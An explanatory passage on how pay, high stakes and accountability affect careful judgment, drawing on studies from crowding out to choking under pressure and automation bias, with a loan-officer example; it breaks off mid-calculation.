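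Before introducing a bonus for accuracy, a bank could apply the test that Ho and colleagues propose. Difficult files take longer and more often go wrong, so the bank would have to give several loan officers the same old applications, with the results removed. If the officers who spend more time on a file predict repayment no better than the others, the bonus will probably slow decisions without reducing the number of bad loans.

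## Can payment weaken other motives or reward the wrong behaviour?

A bonus can make a loan officer's work worse even when she responds to it. It may weaken her other reasons for doing the job well, such as interest or pride, or lead her to put more effort into whatever earns the bonus and less into the rest of her job.

### When a small payment is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that people offered a little money for correct answers did worse than people offered none. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test, choosing questions that depended more on effort than on general knowledge. Every student received 60 Israeli shekels for attending. One group was offered nothing more, and the others could earn 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

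| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct (of 50) | Students with fewer than 16 correct (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

Even a perfect score at the lowest rate added only 5 shekels to the 60 that students already had. The drop in average score from 28.4 without payment to 23.1 at that rate is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because a difference that large could arise by chance about 9 times in 100 (p = 0.0875). Much of the drop also came from students who gave up. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 working paper lists every score, and eight students in the 0.1-shekel group got nothing right, compared with four in the unpaid group. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the paid group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, which is not a significant difference. The tiny payment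 may have led some students to stop trying, but there is little sign that it harmed the thinking of those who continued.

A second experiment produced the same pattern. Pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door, with 30 pairs in each of three groups. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1% of their takings collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. The difference between no payment and 1% was again only marginally significant, but the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

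Most participants did not expect a small payment to backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each question a partner answered correctly, and that they could offer the partner 0.1 shekels out of each shekel earned. Forty-six made the offer. Judging by the averages in the table, they could expect to keep 0.9 × 23.1 = 20.8 shekels, compared with 28.4 if they had offered nothing.

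### Lost interest, bad news or a different kind of deal

Psychologists have usually explained such results by a loss of intrinsic motivation, which *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) defines as motivation that comes from performing the task itself. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci let college students play with a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solutions in the second session only. In the third session, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than those who had not. Deci suggested that people infer their motives partly from their own behaviour, so someone who has solved puzzles for money may conclude that money was the reason.

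Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person rewarded for doing well later showed less interest than about 61% of unrewarded people. Positive feedback increased that time. Unexpected rewards did no later harm, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. This fits Deci's explanation, since people can't have worked for a reward they didn't know about.

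These studies mostly measured what people did after the reward had ended, whereas the students in Haifa did worse while they could still earn money. Loss of interest might explain both results, but the meta-analysis doesn't show this.

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, propose that people learn something from being offered payment. An employer often knows more than a new worker about how hard or dull a task is, or how good she is likely to be at it. If he offers a bonus, she may infer that he expects her to need one.

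Suppose that a trainee values success at 10 units, thinks she has a 60% chance of it, and finds that trying costs her 5 units. Trying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units to her, so she tries. Her employer then offers a bonus of 1 unit for success, and she concludes that the task must be harder than she thought, with only a 40% chance of success. Trying is now worth

0.4 × (10 + 1) = 4.4 units,

which is less than it costs, so she stops. A bonus of 5 units would bring her back, since 0.4 × 15 = 6, provided that the larger offer did not discourage her further. In this example, a small bonus is worse than none and a large one makes up for the bad news.

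Gneezy and Rustichini prefer a third explanation, in which payment changes what people think they have agreed to. Students who were paid only a flat 60 shekels may have felt that they owed the experimenters an honest effort. Students who were also offered 0.1 shekels per answer could decide whether the extra money was worth the trouble, and it was too little.

Psychologists describe a similar change as a move from a social frame to a market frame. In 2004, Heyman and Ariely argued that people respond to the size of a reward when it is cash, but much less when it is a gift. *Effort for Payment*, in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Imada and colleagues in 2022, with a mixed outcome. Across 3,302 participants, the value of a reward mattered more when it was cash, as Heyman and Ariely had claimed, but more valuable gifts helped too.

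Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, tried to separate the last two explanations with 278 students in Toulouse. The students answered 27 visual pattern-completion questions from an intelligence test. Some received €15 for taking part, others received €15 plus one cent per correct answer, and others could choose whether to add the cent. Students who choose the cent learn nothing from it about the experimenters' opinion of them or the task. If small payments do harm because people infer something bad from them, these students should do better than those given the cent without a choice.

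The small payment did not lower performance. Students averaged 18.0 correct answers without the cent, 18.2 when the experimenters added it and 18.8 when the students chose it themselves, and none of the differences was significant. Dessí and Rustichini think the idea of a changed agreement fits their results best overall, but because performance did not drop, their experiment provides little evidence about what would cause a drop. Another group, which earned €1 per answer and no fee, averaged 19.4. They spent longer on the questions but were not significantly more accurate, much like the students in Nairobi who were offered a month's income.

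The students in Toulouse may have been too curious about their own intelligence to care about the money. In a follow-up, 81 of them took another short test after hearing how the experimenters had paid the earlier groups, and this time higher pay improved scores, mostly among the more able students. If curiosity explains the difference, a tiny payment is most likely to do damage when people are working from a mild sense of obligation that they can easily drop.

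### How much does crowding out matter?

In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) call the general claim that rewards destroy interest a myth. An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce had found the negative effects limited and easy for teachers and employers to prevent. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) had already accused Cameron, Pierce and their co-author Eisenberger of confusing control over a reward with feeling that one's actions are one's own. A loan officer on commission, for example, controls how much she earns but may still feel that the bank is steering her.

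Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure motivation. Suppose an unpaid person plays with puzzles for 30 minutes and solves six, while a paid person solves eight in 20 minutes and stops. Pay has reduced the time spent but increased both output and productivity. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes a review by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce of more than 100 tests of pay for enjoyable tasks. None of the tests reported time, output and productivity together, and the typical one had only 15 participants, too few to measure a modest effect precisely.

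*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined results from 183 samples, with 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and sport. People who were more interested in a task tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.26 after correction for unreliable measures. The link persisted when people could earn a reward, but it was weaker when the reward depended directly on the performance being measured (0.30) than when the connection was loose (0.45). This difference may be a mild form of crowding out.

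They also compared interest and incentives as predictors of performance. The figures below are standardised weights, on which 0 means no relationship.

| Type of performance | Interest in the task | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mixed or unclear | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Pay and interest can thus work together, but the low figure for pay and quality is uncertain. Cerasoli and colleagues took it from a review by Jenkins and colleagues that included only six results on quality. Nearly all of Cerasoli and colleagues' own data are correlations, and only five studies manipulated interest experimentally. People who do a task well may come to enjoy it, so the correlation of 0.35 may overstate how much making a dull review more interesting would improve it.

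### Paying for what is easy to count

A bonus can make a reviewer's work worse even if it doesn't reduce her interest in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* by asking why so many employers pay fixed wages. Economists had mainly explained this by risk, since a worker whose pay depends on results can earn less through bad luck. But some employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff would respond strongly to a bonus.

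Their explanation is that most jobs combine several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. A worker has limited time and attention, so a bonus for one task gives her a reason to spend less of both on the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to offer no bonus and rely on the worker's willingness to do a reasonable job.

Suppose a bank employs someone to review loan applications for eight hours a day. She can rush, or she can check each file carefully. A correct decision earns the bank $50 and a wrong one costs it $300. The bank counts the cases she closes, but doesn't find out about her mistakes for years.

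| | Rushing | Taking care |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 20 | 40 |
| Cases closed per day | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions | 15% | 5% |
| Value to the bank per day, before wages | −$60 | $390 |
| Reviewer's pay at $10 per case | $240 | $120 |

Suppose also that she would give up $60 a day for the satisfaction of doing the job properly. On a flat wage of $240 a day she takes care, and the bank gains $390 − $240 = $150. At $10 per case, taking care costs her $120 a day in lost pay, which is more than she would give up, so she rushes even though she cares about accuracy as much as before. The bank gets twice as many closed cases for the same wages but loses $300 a day. She would rush at any rate above $5 per case, because taking care means closing 12 fewer cases a day, and 12 × $5 = $60.

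The bank could try to measure care as well, by re-examining one case in ten and deducting money for each mistake it finds. Rushing produces 3.6 mistakes a day and taking care 0.6, so the auditors would find 0.36 and 0.06 a day on average. Rushing brings her $60 more than her satisfaction in careful work is worth, so the deduction would have to exceed

$60 / (0.36 − 0.06) = $200

per mistake, which is the pay for 20 cases. She would then be exposed to a good deal of luck in which files the auditors happened to pick. Holmstrom and Milgrom also apply their model to job design. An employer can separate the tasks that are easy to measure from those that are not, and pay a strong bonus only to the people doing the former.

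Workers can shift their effort towards what an employer sees even without a bonus for it. In a field experiment reported in *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy measured every aspect of workers' effort without the workers' knowledge. Workers who received an unexpected benefit from their employer responded by putting more effort into what he could observe and less into what he couldn't. So removing the bonus per case would not guarantee that a reviewer takes care over what nobody checks.

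### After the payment stops

The reviewer should slow down when the bank returns to a flat wage if she rushed only because careful work earned her less, but she may keep rushing if the bonus changed her view of the work. The trainee who concluded from a bonus that she had a 40% chance of success still believes it when the bonus ends. Trying is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units to her, less than the 5 units of effort it takes. Bénabou and Tirole therefore predict that incentives can reduce effort in the long run even if they raise it a little at first.

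The best-known evidence of lasting damage comes from another 2000 study by Gneezy and Rustichini, of day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and ending the fine did not restore their earlier motivation, as Uno and Takahashi note in a Japanese review of this research. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. The result may not carry over to mental effort, because being punctual out of consideration for a teacher is very different from reading a file carefully.

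Goswami and Urminsky (2017), in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement*, followed people for longer after a temporary reward ended. Engagement reliably fell at first, but then returned to its starting level or rose above it. Goswami and Urminsky think people were taking a break after working hard rather than losing interest. The dip was smaller when the task was easier, as one would expect if people needed a rest. It was also smaller when the reward had been larger, which is hard to explain if larger rewards displace more interest.

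This changes how to read the older experiments, many of which measured free choice soon after payment stopped. Suppose someone normally completes 10 tasks a day. She completes 15 a day during a three-day bonus, 7 on the day after it, and then 10 a day again. A researcher who looks only at the day after the bonus will report that pay reduced her motivation, although she completed 12 more tasks over the four days than she would have without the bonus.

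Chicago Booth's *2015-16 IGM Year in Review* adds that recent field studies of temporary incentives had not found lasting harm either. A short drop after payment ends is therefore well supported, while a permanent one seems to be the exception. But a reviewer can be engaged without being careful, and one who has learned to close a case in 20 minutes may keep the habit after the bonus ends. A bank that withdraws a bonus would need to compare the quality of those officers' decisions with that of officers who never had one, for some weeks, to tell a temporary drop from a lasting change.

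## Why can very high stakes make people perform worse?

A very large bonus can make people perform below their skill even while they try harder. This is called choking under pressure. It differs from giving up, which some of the students in Haifa seem to have done when offered a tiny payment, and from ordinary failure, which is common even among skilled people.

A single failure can't show whether pressure or chance caused it. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues, 2021) begins with an American football kicker who missed a last-minute kick that would have won a 2015 playoff game. He had not missed from that distance all season. From 2001 to 2019, NFL kickers made 75% of regular-season attempts from 40 to 55 yards, but only 66% when less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game. A kicker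 who succeeds three times in four will still miss some important kicks by chance. Even the gap between 75% and 66% could have another cause, since a team running out of time may attempt a difficult kick that it would otherwise pass up.

Researchers can remove such differences by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning how much money each person plays for, so that the groups should be equally skilled. If the people playing for more money then score lower, the stakes are the likely cause. To call this choking, the researchers also need some sign that people were still trying.

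### Most of a month's spending for one game

Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in a rural town in India in late 2002 (*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, 2009). They recruited 87 residents, who had 5.6 years of schooling on average. About half owned a television and none owned a car. Each person played six games in random order, with no other participants present.

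In each game, people earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees (about 8 cents, 83 cents or $8.35), depending on their group, for reaching a "very good" level of performance. They earned half as much for a "good" level and nothing below that. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so someone in the highest-paid group could earn about 80% of a month's spending from one game and nearly five months' worth from all six. Someone in the lowest-paid group could earn up to 24 rupees in total, or about a day and a half's spending.

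In Packing Quarters, people had four minutes to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. Eight fit easily, but all nine fit only in a particular arrangement. In Simon, players repeated a sequence of coloured lights flashed by an electronic toy. In the digit game, the experimenter read out numbers, stopped without warning, and asked for the last three. The other games depended on movement. In Labyrinth, players steered a steel ball past holes in a tilting board. In Dart Ball, they threw tennis balls at a target, and in Roll-Up, they spread two rods apart to drop a ball into the furthest hole.

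The table shows how much of the possible money each group won, according to the 2005 working paper by Ariely and colleagues.

| Game | Main demand | Share won, 4 rupees | Share won, 40 rupees | Share won, 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Creativity | 26.8% | 38.3% | 5.2% |
| Simon | Concentration | 48.2% | 46.7% | 24.2% |
| Last three digits | Concentration | 53.6% | 55.0% | 39.7% |
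| Labyrinth | Movement | 42.9% | 26.7% | 15.6% |
| Dart Ball | Movement | 17.9% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Roll-Up | Movement | 23.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| All six | | 35.4% | 36.7% | 19.5% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made no reliable difference overall, but raising it to 400 cut the share of the prize that people won almost in half. People reached the top level of performance in 25.6% of games for 4 rupees, 22.2% for 40 and 6.3% for 400. In the game Packing Quarters, none of the 29 people playing for 400 rupees reached it, compared with 17 of the 58 playing for less.

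The overall drop is far too large to be explained by chance, but the results for single games are less certain. When Ariely and colleagues compared the top group with the other two combined, the drop in earnings was significant only for Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth. In Dart Ball, the top group won a larger share than the lowest group. The researchers had expected large prizes to disrupt movement and creativity but not concentration, so the result for Simon surprised them. However, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably show that large prizes harm performance more in some games than in others.

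Measuring performance by the prize level people reached also makes the drop look steeper than it was. In Simon, the share who reached the top level of eight lights fell from 32% when the prize was 4 rupees to 3.5% when it was 400. The longest sequence people repeated also clearly fell, but by much less, from an average of 6.5 lights to 5.2.

### Adding numbers and pressing keys

The villagers may have done worse because the games were unfamiliar, or because such a generous offer made them think the games must be very hard. A second experiment addressed some of these doubts. It tested 24 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) near the end of a semester, when students tend to be short of money.

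The students did two tasks for four minutes each. In one, they looked at grids of 12 numbers and found the two in each grid that added up to 10. In the other, they pressed two keys on a keyboard alternately, as many times as they could. After practising both tasks without pay, every student did them once for low stakes and once for high stakes, and half the students started with the low stakes. At low stakes, students earned nothing for solving nine or fewer grids, $15 for solving 10, and $1.50 for each further grid, up to a total of $30. The key-pressing task paid similar amounts, starting at 600 alternations. At high stakes, all the payments were ten times as large, so a student could earn about $300 on each task.

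With more money at stake, students did better at pressing keys and worse at adding. The improvement in key-pressing suggests that they wanted the money and worked harder for it, so loss of interest is a poor explanation for why they got worse at adding. The order of the stakes made no significant difference. Ariely and colleagues take this as a sign that students were not reacting to what they inferred about the task from the size of the offer.

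The evidence for the drop in adding performance is weaker than the evidence from India. The fall in the share of students who solved at least 10 grids was only marginally significant (p = 0.056), although the fall in the share of possible earnings was clearer (p = 0.014). The tests also appear to treat the 96 scores as coming from 96 people, although each student supplied four, so these p-values are only approximate.

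A third experiment replaced large prizes with an audience. At the University of Chicago, 39 students had one minute at a time to unscramble three words, for 33 cents a word. In some rounds everyone worked in private, and in others one student stood beside the experimenter and worked in front of the group. Students solved 1.16 words per round in private and 0.67 in public, and the drop was about the same for men and women. Standing up to work from an enlarged sheet may have been awkward, but the drop is large. Thinking while an audience watches seems to be much harder than preparing for an audience that will ask questions later, as people did in Tetlock's experiments.

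Later research on money has not settled how common such drops are. Yamada, Miyata and Kudo (2025), in *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes*, note that performance rises and then falls as payment grows in some studies but not in others.

### Worry, self-consciousness and arousal

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for choking. *Choking under pressure*, a review of the brain research, treats the main ones as complementary, but they imply different things about which tasks will suffer.

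One explanation is that worry uses up working memory, the limited amount of information people can hold in mind while they work on it. A student looking for two numbers that add up to 10 has to remember one while she looks for the other. If she starts thinking about what she could do with $300, or how she will feel if she doesn't win it, she may forget the number and have to start again. If so, high stakes should do more harm on tasks that require people to keep more in their heads. They should not harm key-pressing, which is what happened at MIT, and letting people write down their intermediate steps should reduce the harm on other tasks.

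Another explanation is that pressure makes people attend to things they normally do without thinking. *Facing the fear*, a review of research relevant to musicians, credits versions of this idea to Masters and to Beilock and Carr. A pianist who starts to think about each finger loses the fluency she gained from practice. If this is the cause, experts should suffer more than beginners, who have to think about each step anyway. In an Australian study cited by Ariely and colleagues, elite basketball players made a smaller share of their free throws in games than in training, which fits this explanation. It explains the results from India less well, because the villagers presumably had no practised routine for playing Simon or Labyrinth that pressure could disrupt.

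Each explanation applies to a different kind of task, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Worry should harm reasoning that depends on working memory, while self-consciousness should harm practised skills. The review *Under pressure*, which covers humans and other species, lists movement and working memory as the abilities that pressure has harmed in people. Judgment at work can draw on both working memory and practised skill. A loan officer needs working memory to compare three repayment schedules in her head. An experienced colleague who sees at a glance that a balance sheet looks wrong is using a practised skill, and he might do this less well if he tried to monitor each step.

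A third explanation is too much arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with excitement or fear. In 1908, Yerkes and Dodson found that animals learned to avoid electric shocks fastest when the shocks were of medium strength. Psychologists have since proposed that performance in general rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, and that the peak comes at a higher level of arousal for easy tasks than for difficult ones. High arousal may also narrow attention. That would be a particular problem in Packing Quarters, where people have to abandon the obvious arrangement to find the right one.

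Researchers can test this explanation only if they measure arousal separately, because otherwise it can fit almost any result. If performance falls, they can say the stakes were past the peak, and if it rises, they can say the stakes were not. Yamada and colleagues tried to measure arousal separately. They had 15 men press a sensor with a finger at 10% of their full strength, aiming for ten successes in a row. As a run of successes grew, the men's heart rates rose by as much as 20 beats a minute, compared with 10 or fewer in most earlier studies of pressure, and their presses became more accurate. Another 15 men aimed for 100 successes in total, so a single miss mattered little, and neither their heart rate nor their accuracy changed during a run.

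A racing heart therefore does not always spoil performance. Changes in heart rate did not statistically account for the improvement, so something else about the run must have helped the men concentrate. The task was simple, and with a longer run or a harder task, their performance might have peaked and then declined. A follow-up, *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline*, reports that performance did eventually fall.

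### Fear of losing a prize

People may also choke because they start to treat the prize as theirs before they have won it. Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, tested this with a task in which people steered a virtual weight attached to a spring and had to bring both their hand and the weight to rest in a target. Everyone practised 500 times on the first day, and the researchers then set the size of each person's target according to their success rate. On the second day, 18 people did the task in a brain scanner for prizes of $0 to $100.

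People did best for mid-sized prizes when the target was hard to hit, but prize size made no clear difference when it was easy. With larger prizes, the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards, became more active when people first saw the offer but less active during the movement. Earlier research had found the same drop in activity when people faced possible losses, so Chib and colleagues suspected that people saw the money first as a possible gain and then as a possible loss.

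To check, they measured how strongly people disliked losses in a separate gambling task. The typical person gave a loss about 2.1 times as much weight as a gain of the same size. She would refuse to bet $10 on the toss of a coin, for example, unless she stood to win at least $21. Suppose that she has a 60% chance of winning $100 in the spring task. If she thinks of the money as a possible gain, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 units to her. If she already thinks of it as hers, she has nothing to gain and a 40% chance of losing it, so the attempt is worth

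−2.1 × 0.4 × 100 = −84 units.

Attempting a task becomes more unpleasant as the prize grows. Among 32 people, those who disliked losses more had larger drops in performance at high stakes (correlation 0.53), and their performance peaked at smaller prizes. A general dislike of risk did not predict these drops.

The link between dislike of losses and choking may not be reliable. *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure* reports no significant link between the two (p = 0.36). It also reports that people choked less when they changed how they thought about the prize, so how people think about the money may matter even if a gambling task can't identify who will choke. The explanation is also incomplete. A person who dreads losing $100 has a strong reason to try hard, so dread alone doesn't explain why her hand misses the target. She must also become distracted, too careful,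 or tense.

### Monkeys reaching for a jackpot

A study of monkeys suggests that very high stakes can hurt performance by making them too careful. Smoulder and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly into a small target and hold it there. A signal at the start of each attempt showed whether success would bring a small, medium, large or "jackpot" reward. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and came up in only 5% of attempts.

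All three animals succeeded more often for large rewards than for small ones, by between 8 and 25 percentage points. For the jackpot, their success rates then fell by 25, 10 and 17 points. They understood the signals, since they always chose the jackpot when they could pick between two rewards. The drop appeared in 24 of the 25 sessions, so they did not get used to the jackpot quickly.

The researchers tested the effects of the jackpot's size and rarity separately in one of the monkeys. A large reward that came up as rarely as the jackpot lowered its success rate by 4.1 points, and a jackpot that came up as often as the other rewards lowered it by 4.5. Neither drop was statistically significant, while the rare jackpot still lowered success by more than 14 points. For this animal at least, a reward had to be both very large and very unusual to hurt performance substantially.

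The monkeys' movements suggest that they failed partly because they were too cautious. As the reward grew, they covered less of the distance in the first quick part of the reach and spent longer homing in on the target. They often overshot it for small rewards, but for the jackpot they more often stopped short or ran out of time. Caution doesn't explain all their mistakes, though, because some looked impulsive, such as moving before the signal to start.

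Smoulder, Marino and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the brain in *A neural basis of choking under pressure*. Neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, settle into a preparatory pattern of activity before a quick movement. As the reward grew from small to large, this activity moved closer to the best pattern for the coming reach, but it moved away again with the jackpot reward. According to The Medical Republic's *Why we choke under pressure*, this explanation fitted the recordings better than two others, that the animals had too little drive or that their neurons became more erratic. The neuroscientist Bita Moghaddam told Scientific American that other brain regions could also be involved.

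These findings apply only partly to human reasoning. A reach is over almost at once and depends heavily on how well the brain has prepared it, whereas someone deciding on a loan can think for an hour, notice a mistake and start again. No study of the motor cortex shows what happens during that hour. The monkey experiments do show that a reward can cause choking without an audience to impress or a reputation to lose. The monkeys' caution is also relevant, because people may slow down for the same reason when a judgment matters to them.

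### Why the students in Nairobi did not choke

The students in Nairobi who could earn a month's income spent 39% longer on each question but did not become less accurate. If large prizes harmed thinking in general, these students should have done worse.

Part of the explanation is that some of their scores had little room to fall. Few students could solve the abstract problems even at the standard bonus, so nervousness could not have lowered those scores much. This does not explain the results on the other tasks. In the card task about underage drinking, 59% of answers were correct at the standard bonus, and a rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the high bonus could have lowered this by at most about 9 percentage points. In India, by contrast, the share of people who reached at least the "good" level in Simon fell by about 32 percentage points between the middle and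 the top prize.

Enke and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain the different results. They used standard tests of reasoning errors, while the villagers threw balls, remembered sequences and fitted pieces into a frame. This explains only part of the difference, because performance also fell on the adding task at MIT, which was mental work too.

Time limits may account for much of the remaining difference. The students in Nairobi had more time than they needed, so taking more care cost them nothing. The MIT students had only four minutes. Suppose that one of them normally needs 20 seconds per grid. She solves

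240 / 20 = 12 grids

and earns $180 at high stakes. If she becomes as careful as the students in Nairobi and takes 39% longer, she has time for

240 / (20 × 1.39) ≈ 8.6 grids.

She finishes eight, below the minimum of ten, and earns nothing. Her score has dropped by a third, although she can add as well as before and has made no mistakes. The monkeys that ran out of time before earning a jackpot had a similar problem.

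Time pressure can't explain everything, because most of the games in India limited the number of attempts, not the time. But players could not undo pressing the wrong light in Simon or letting a ball fall through a hole. In Nairobi, a student whose mind wandered to the money could reread the question. The chance to recover from a lapse may therefore matter more than whether a task is mental or physical. Worry would still interrupt people's thinking, but they could correct the lapse before it affected their answers.

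The number and size of the prizes differed too. The villagers could win six large prizes, one after another, while the students in Nairobi could win only one, which depended on either of two answers. Each answer mattered less, and the total was smaller relative to what people had to live on. The stakes may therefore have been too low to make the Nairobi students choke. This is probably not the main reason, because $300 is unlikely to have been several months' spending for MIT students, and their adding scores still fell.

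The villagers may also have felt more closely watched than the students in Nairobi, who answered questions on a computer. Each villager played with no other participants around, and every miss was immediately obvious. The experimenters watched all three groups of villagers, so scrutiny alone can't have caused the difference between them, but it may have made the largest prize harder to ignore.

Nobody can confidently choose between these explanations, because the experiments differed in all these ways at once. Researchers could give the Nairobi questions to new students, offering each a small or very large bonus and limiting some to a few minutes. If the large bonus lowered scores only under the time limit, lost time would be the likely cause. Recording how many questions the students reached would show whether they made more mistakes or answered fewer questions.

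### Which judgments are at risk

Very high stakes are most likely to hurt performance when people have to keep a lot in their heads, have little time, and can't correct mistakes. A loan officer negotiating an interest rate while the customer waits is in this position, especially if most of her annual bonus depends on the deal. So is a trader who has to respond to a price within seconds. Even without a deadline, high stakes may hurt judgments that need an unexpected idea, such as a new way to restructure a failing restaurant's debt, if wanting the reward keeps people fixed on the usual options.

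High stakes are much less likely to harm the performance of an officer who reviews a written application over several days, because she can write down her figures, leave the file overnight and check it in the morning. The Nairobi results suggest that a large bonus is unlikely to make her much less accurate.

A bank that wants to pay for accuracy in fast, live decisions could spread the money over many of them, so that no single decision is worth a large part of a year's pay. The monkey that coped with frequent jackpots offers slight support for this, though it was only one animal. The bank could also let officers work out the limits of an offer on paper before they meet the customer, so they have less to keep in mind when the pressure is highest.

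## Does accountability make people check an automated aid?

A loan officer without an aid has to reach her own decision, even if she does it carelessly. If a computer recommends a decision on every application, she can finish her work without opening the files. An employer who holds her accountable for her decisions hopes she will open the files anyway and notice when the computer is wrong.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

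Researchers who study automated aids count two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. The officer makes one if her system, which usually warns her about forged payslips, misses a forgery and she does too. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking other evidence or despite contrary evidence. She makes one if the system misreads an applicant's income and tells her to refuse him, and she does so although his bank statements show the right figure.

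To avoid commission errors, someone using an automated aid has to check what it tells them, and to avoid omission errors, they have to look for problems when nothing on the screen prompts them to. Checking does not always help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) cites earlier research in which some people looked at the necessary information and still followed the system's incorrect advice.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA, studied both errors in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their plane lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker.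 Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid made mistakes, while the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not have blind faith in it.

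Even so, the aid helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.0 correct responses, against 71.9 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 and 83.7. An employer therefore shouldn't want people to ignore an aid like this one. Accountability is useful if it prevents more errors when the aid fails than it causes when the aid works.

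Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This was only a correlation, but it made accountability an obvious remedy to try.

### Answering for accuracy, speed or steering

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that remedy in an experiment published in 2000, using a similar simulated flight. They held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy or speed of their responses, or for their steering. A comparison group was not held accountable.

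In one experiment, accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced errors, but accountability for speed or steering did not. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites this experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. Kupfer and colleagues report that students who knew beforehand that they were responsible for the quality of their decisions also checked the aid's recommendations more.

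This may be because accountability for steering gives a student more reason to watch the moving circle, and she can't watch the gauges at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

A student held accountable for her speed does best by pressing the button as soon as the aid names it. Suppose that looking at the gauge first takes two seconds, and that six of the aid's 94 announcements are wrong. Checking all 94 takes her 188 seconds and prevents up to six errors. That is worthwhile if she is accountable for accuracy, but if she is accountable only for speed, checking only slows her down. The reviewer who rushed when the bank paid her for each case, in the kind of problem Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, was in much the same position.

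A bank that holds officers accountable for how many files they close should therefore not expect them to check the computer's recommendations. To get them to check, it would have to hold them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for the checks themselves.

When Wilkins reviewed the literature in 2019, he found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In it, 52 undergraduates searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins counts it as further evidence that accountability reduces errors. Two experiments in which students supervised an aid for a single short session are a narrow basis for a general claim.

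### Pilots who already felt accountable

Airline pilots know much more about automation than students do, and mistakes can have far worse consequences for them. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment in which pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights. The automation sometimes failed, which gave the pilots opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

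The researchers then compared the pilots by whether they said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. Those who said they did were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

It is tempting to conclude that feeling accountable made them careful. But the researchers did not decide who would feel accountable, so the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start. Imagine 100 pilots, half of them conscientious. Conscientious pilots make an error on 20% of flights and the others on 60%, and feeling accountable has no effect on either group. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 conscientious pilots feel accountable, but only 10 of the other 50 do. The error rate among pilots who feel accountable is then

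(40 × 20% + 10 × 60%) / 50 = 28%,

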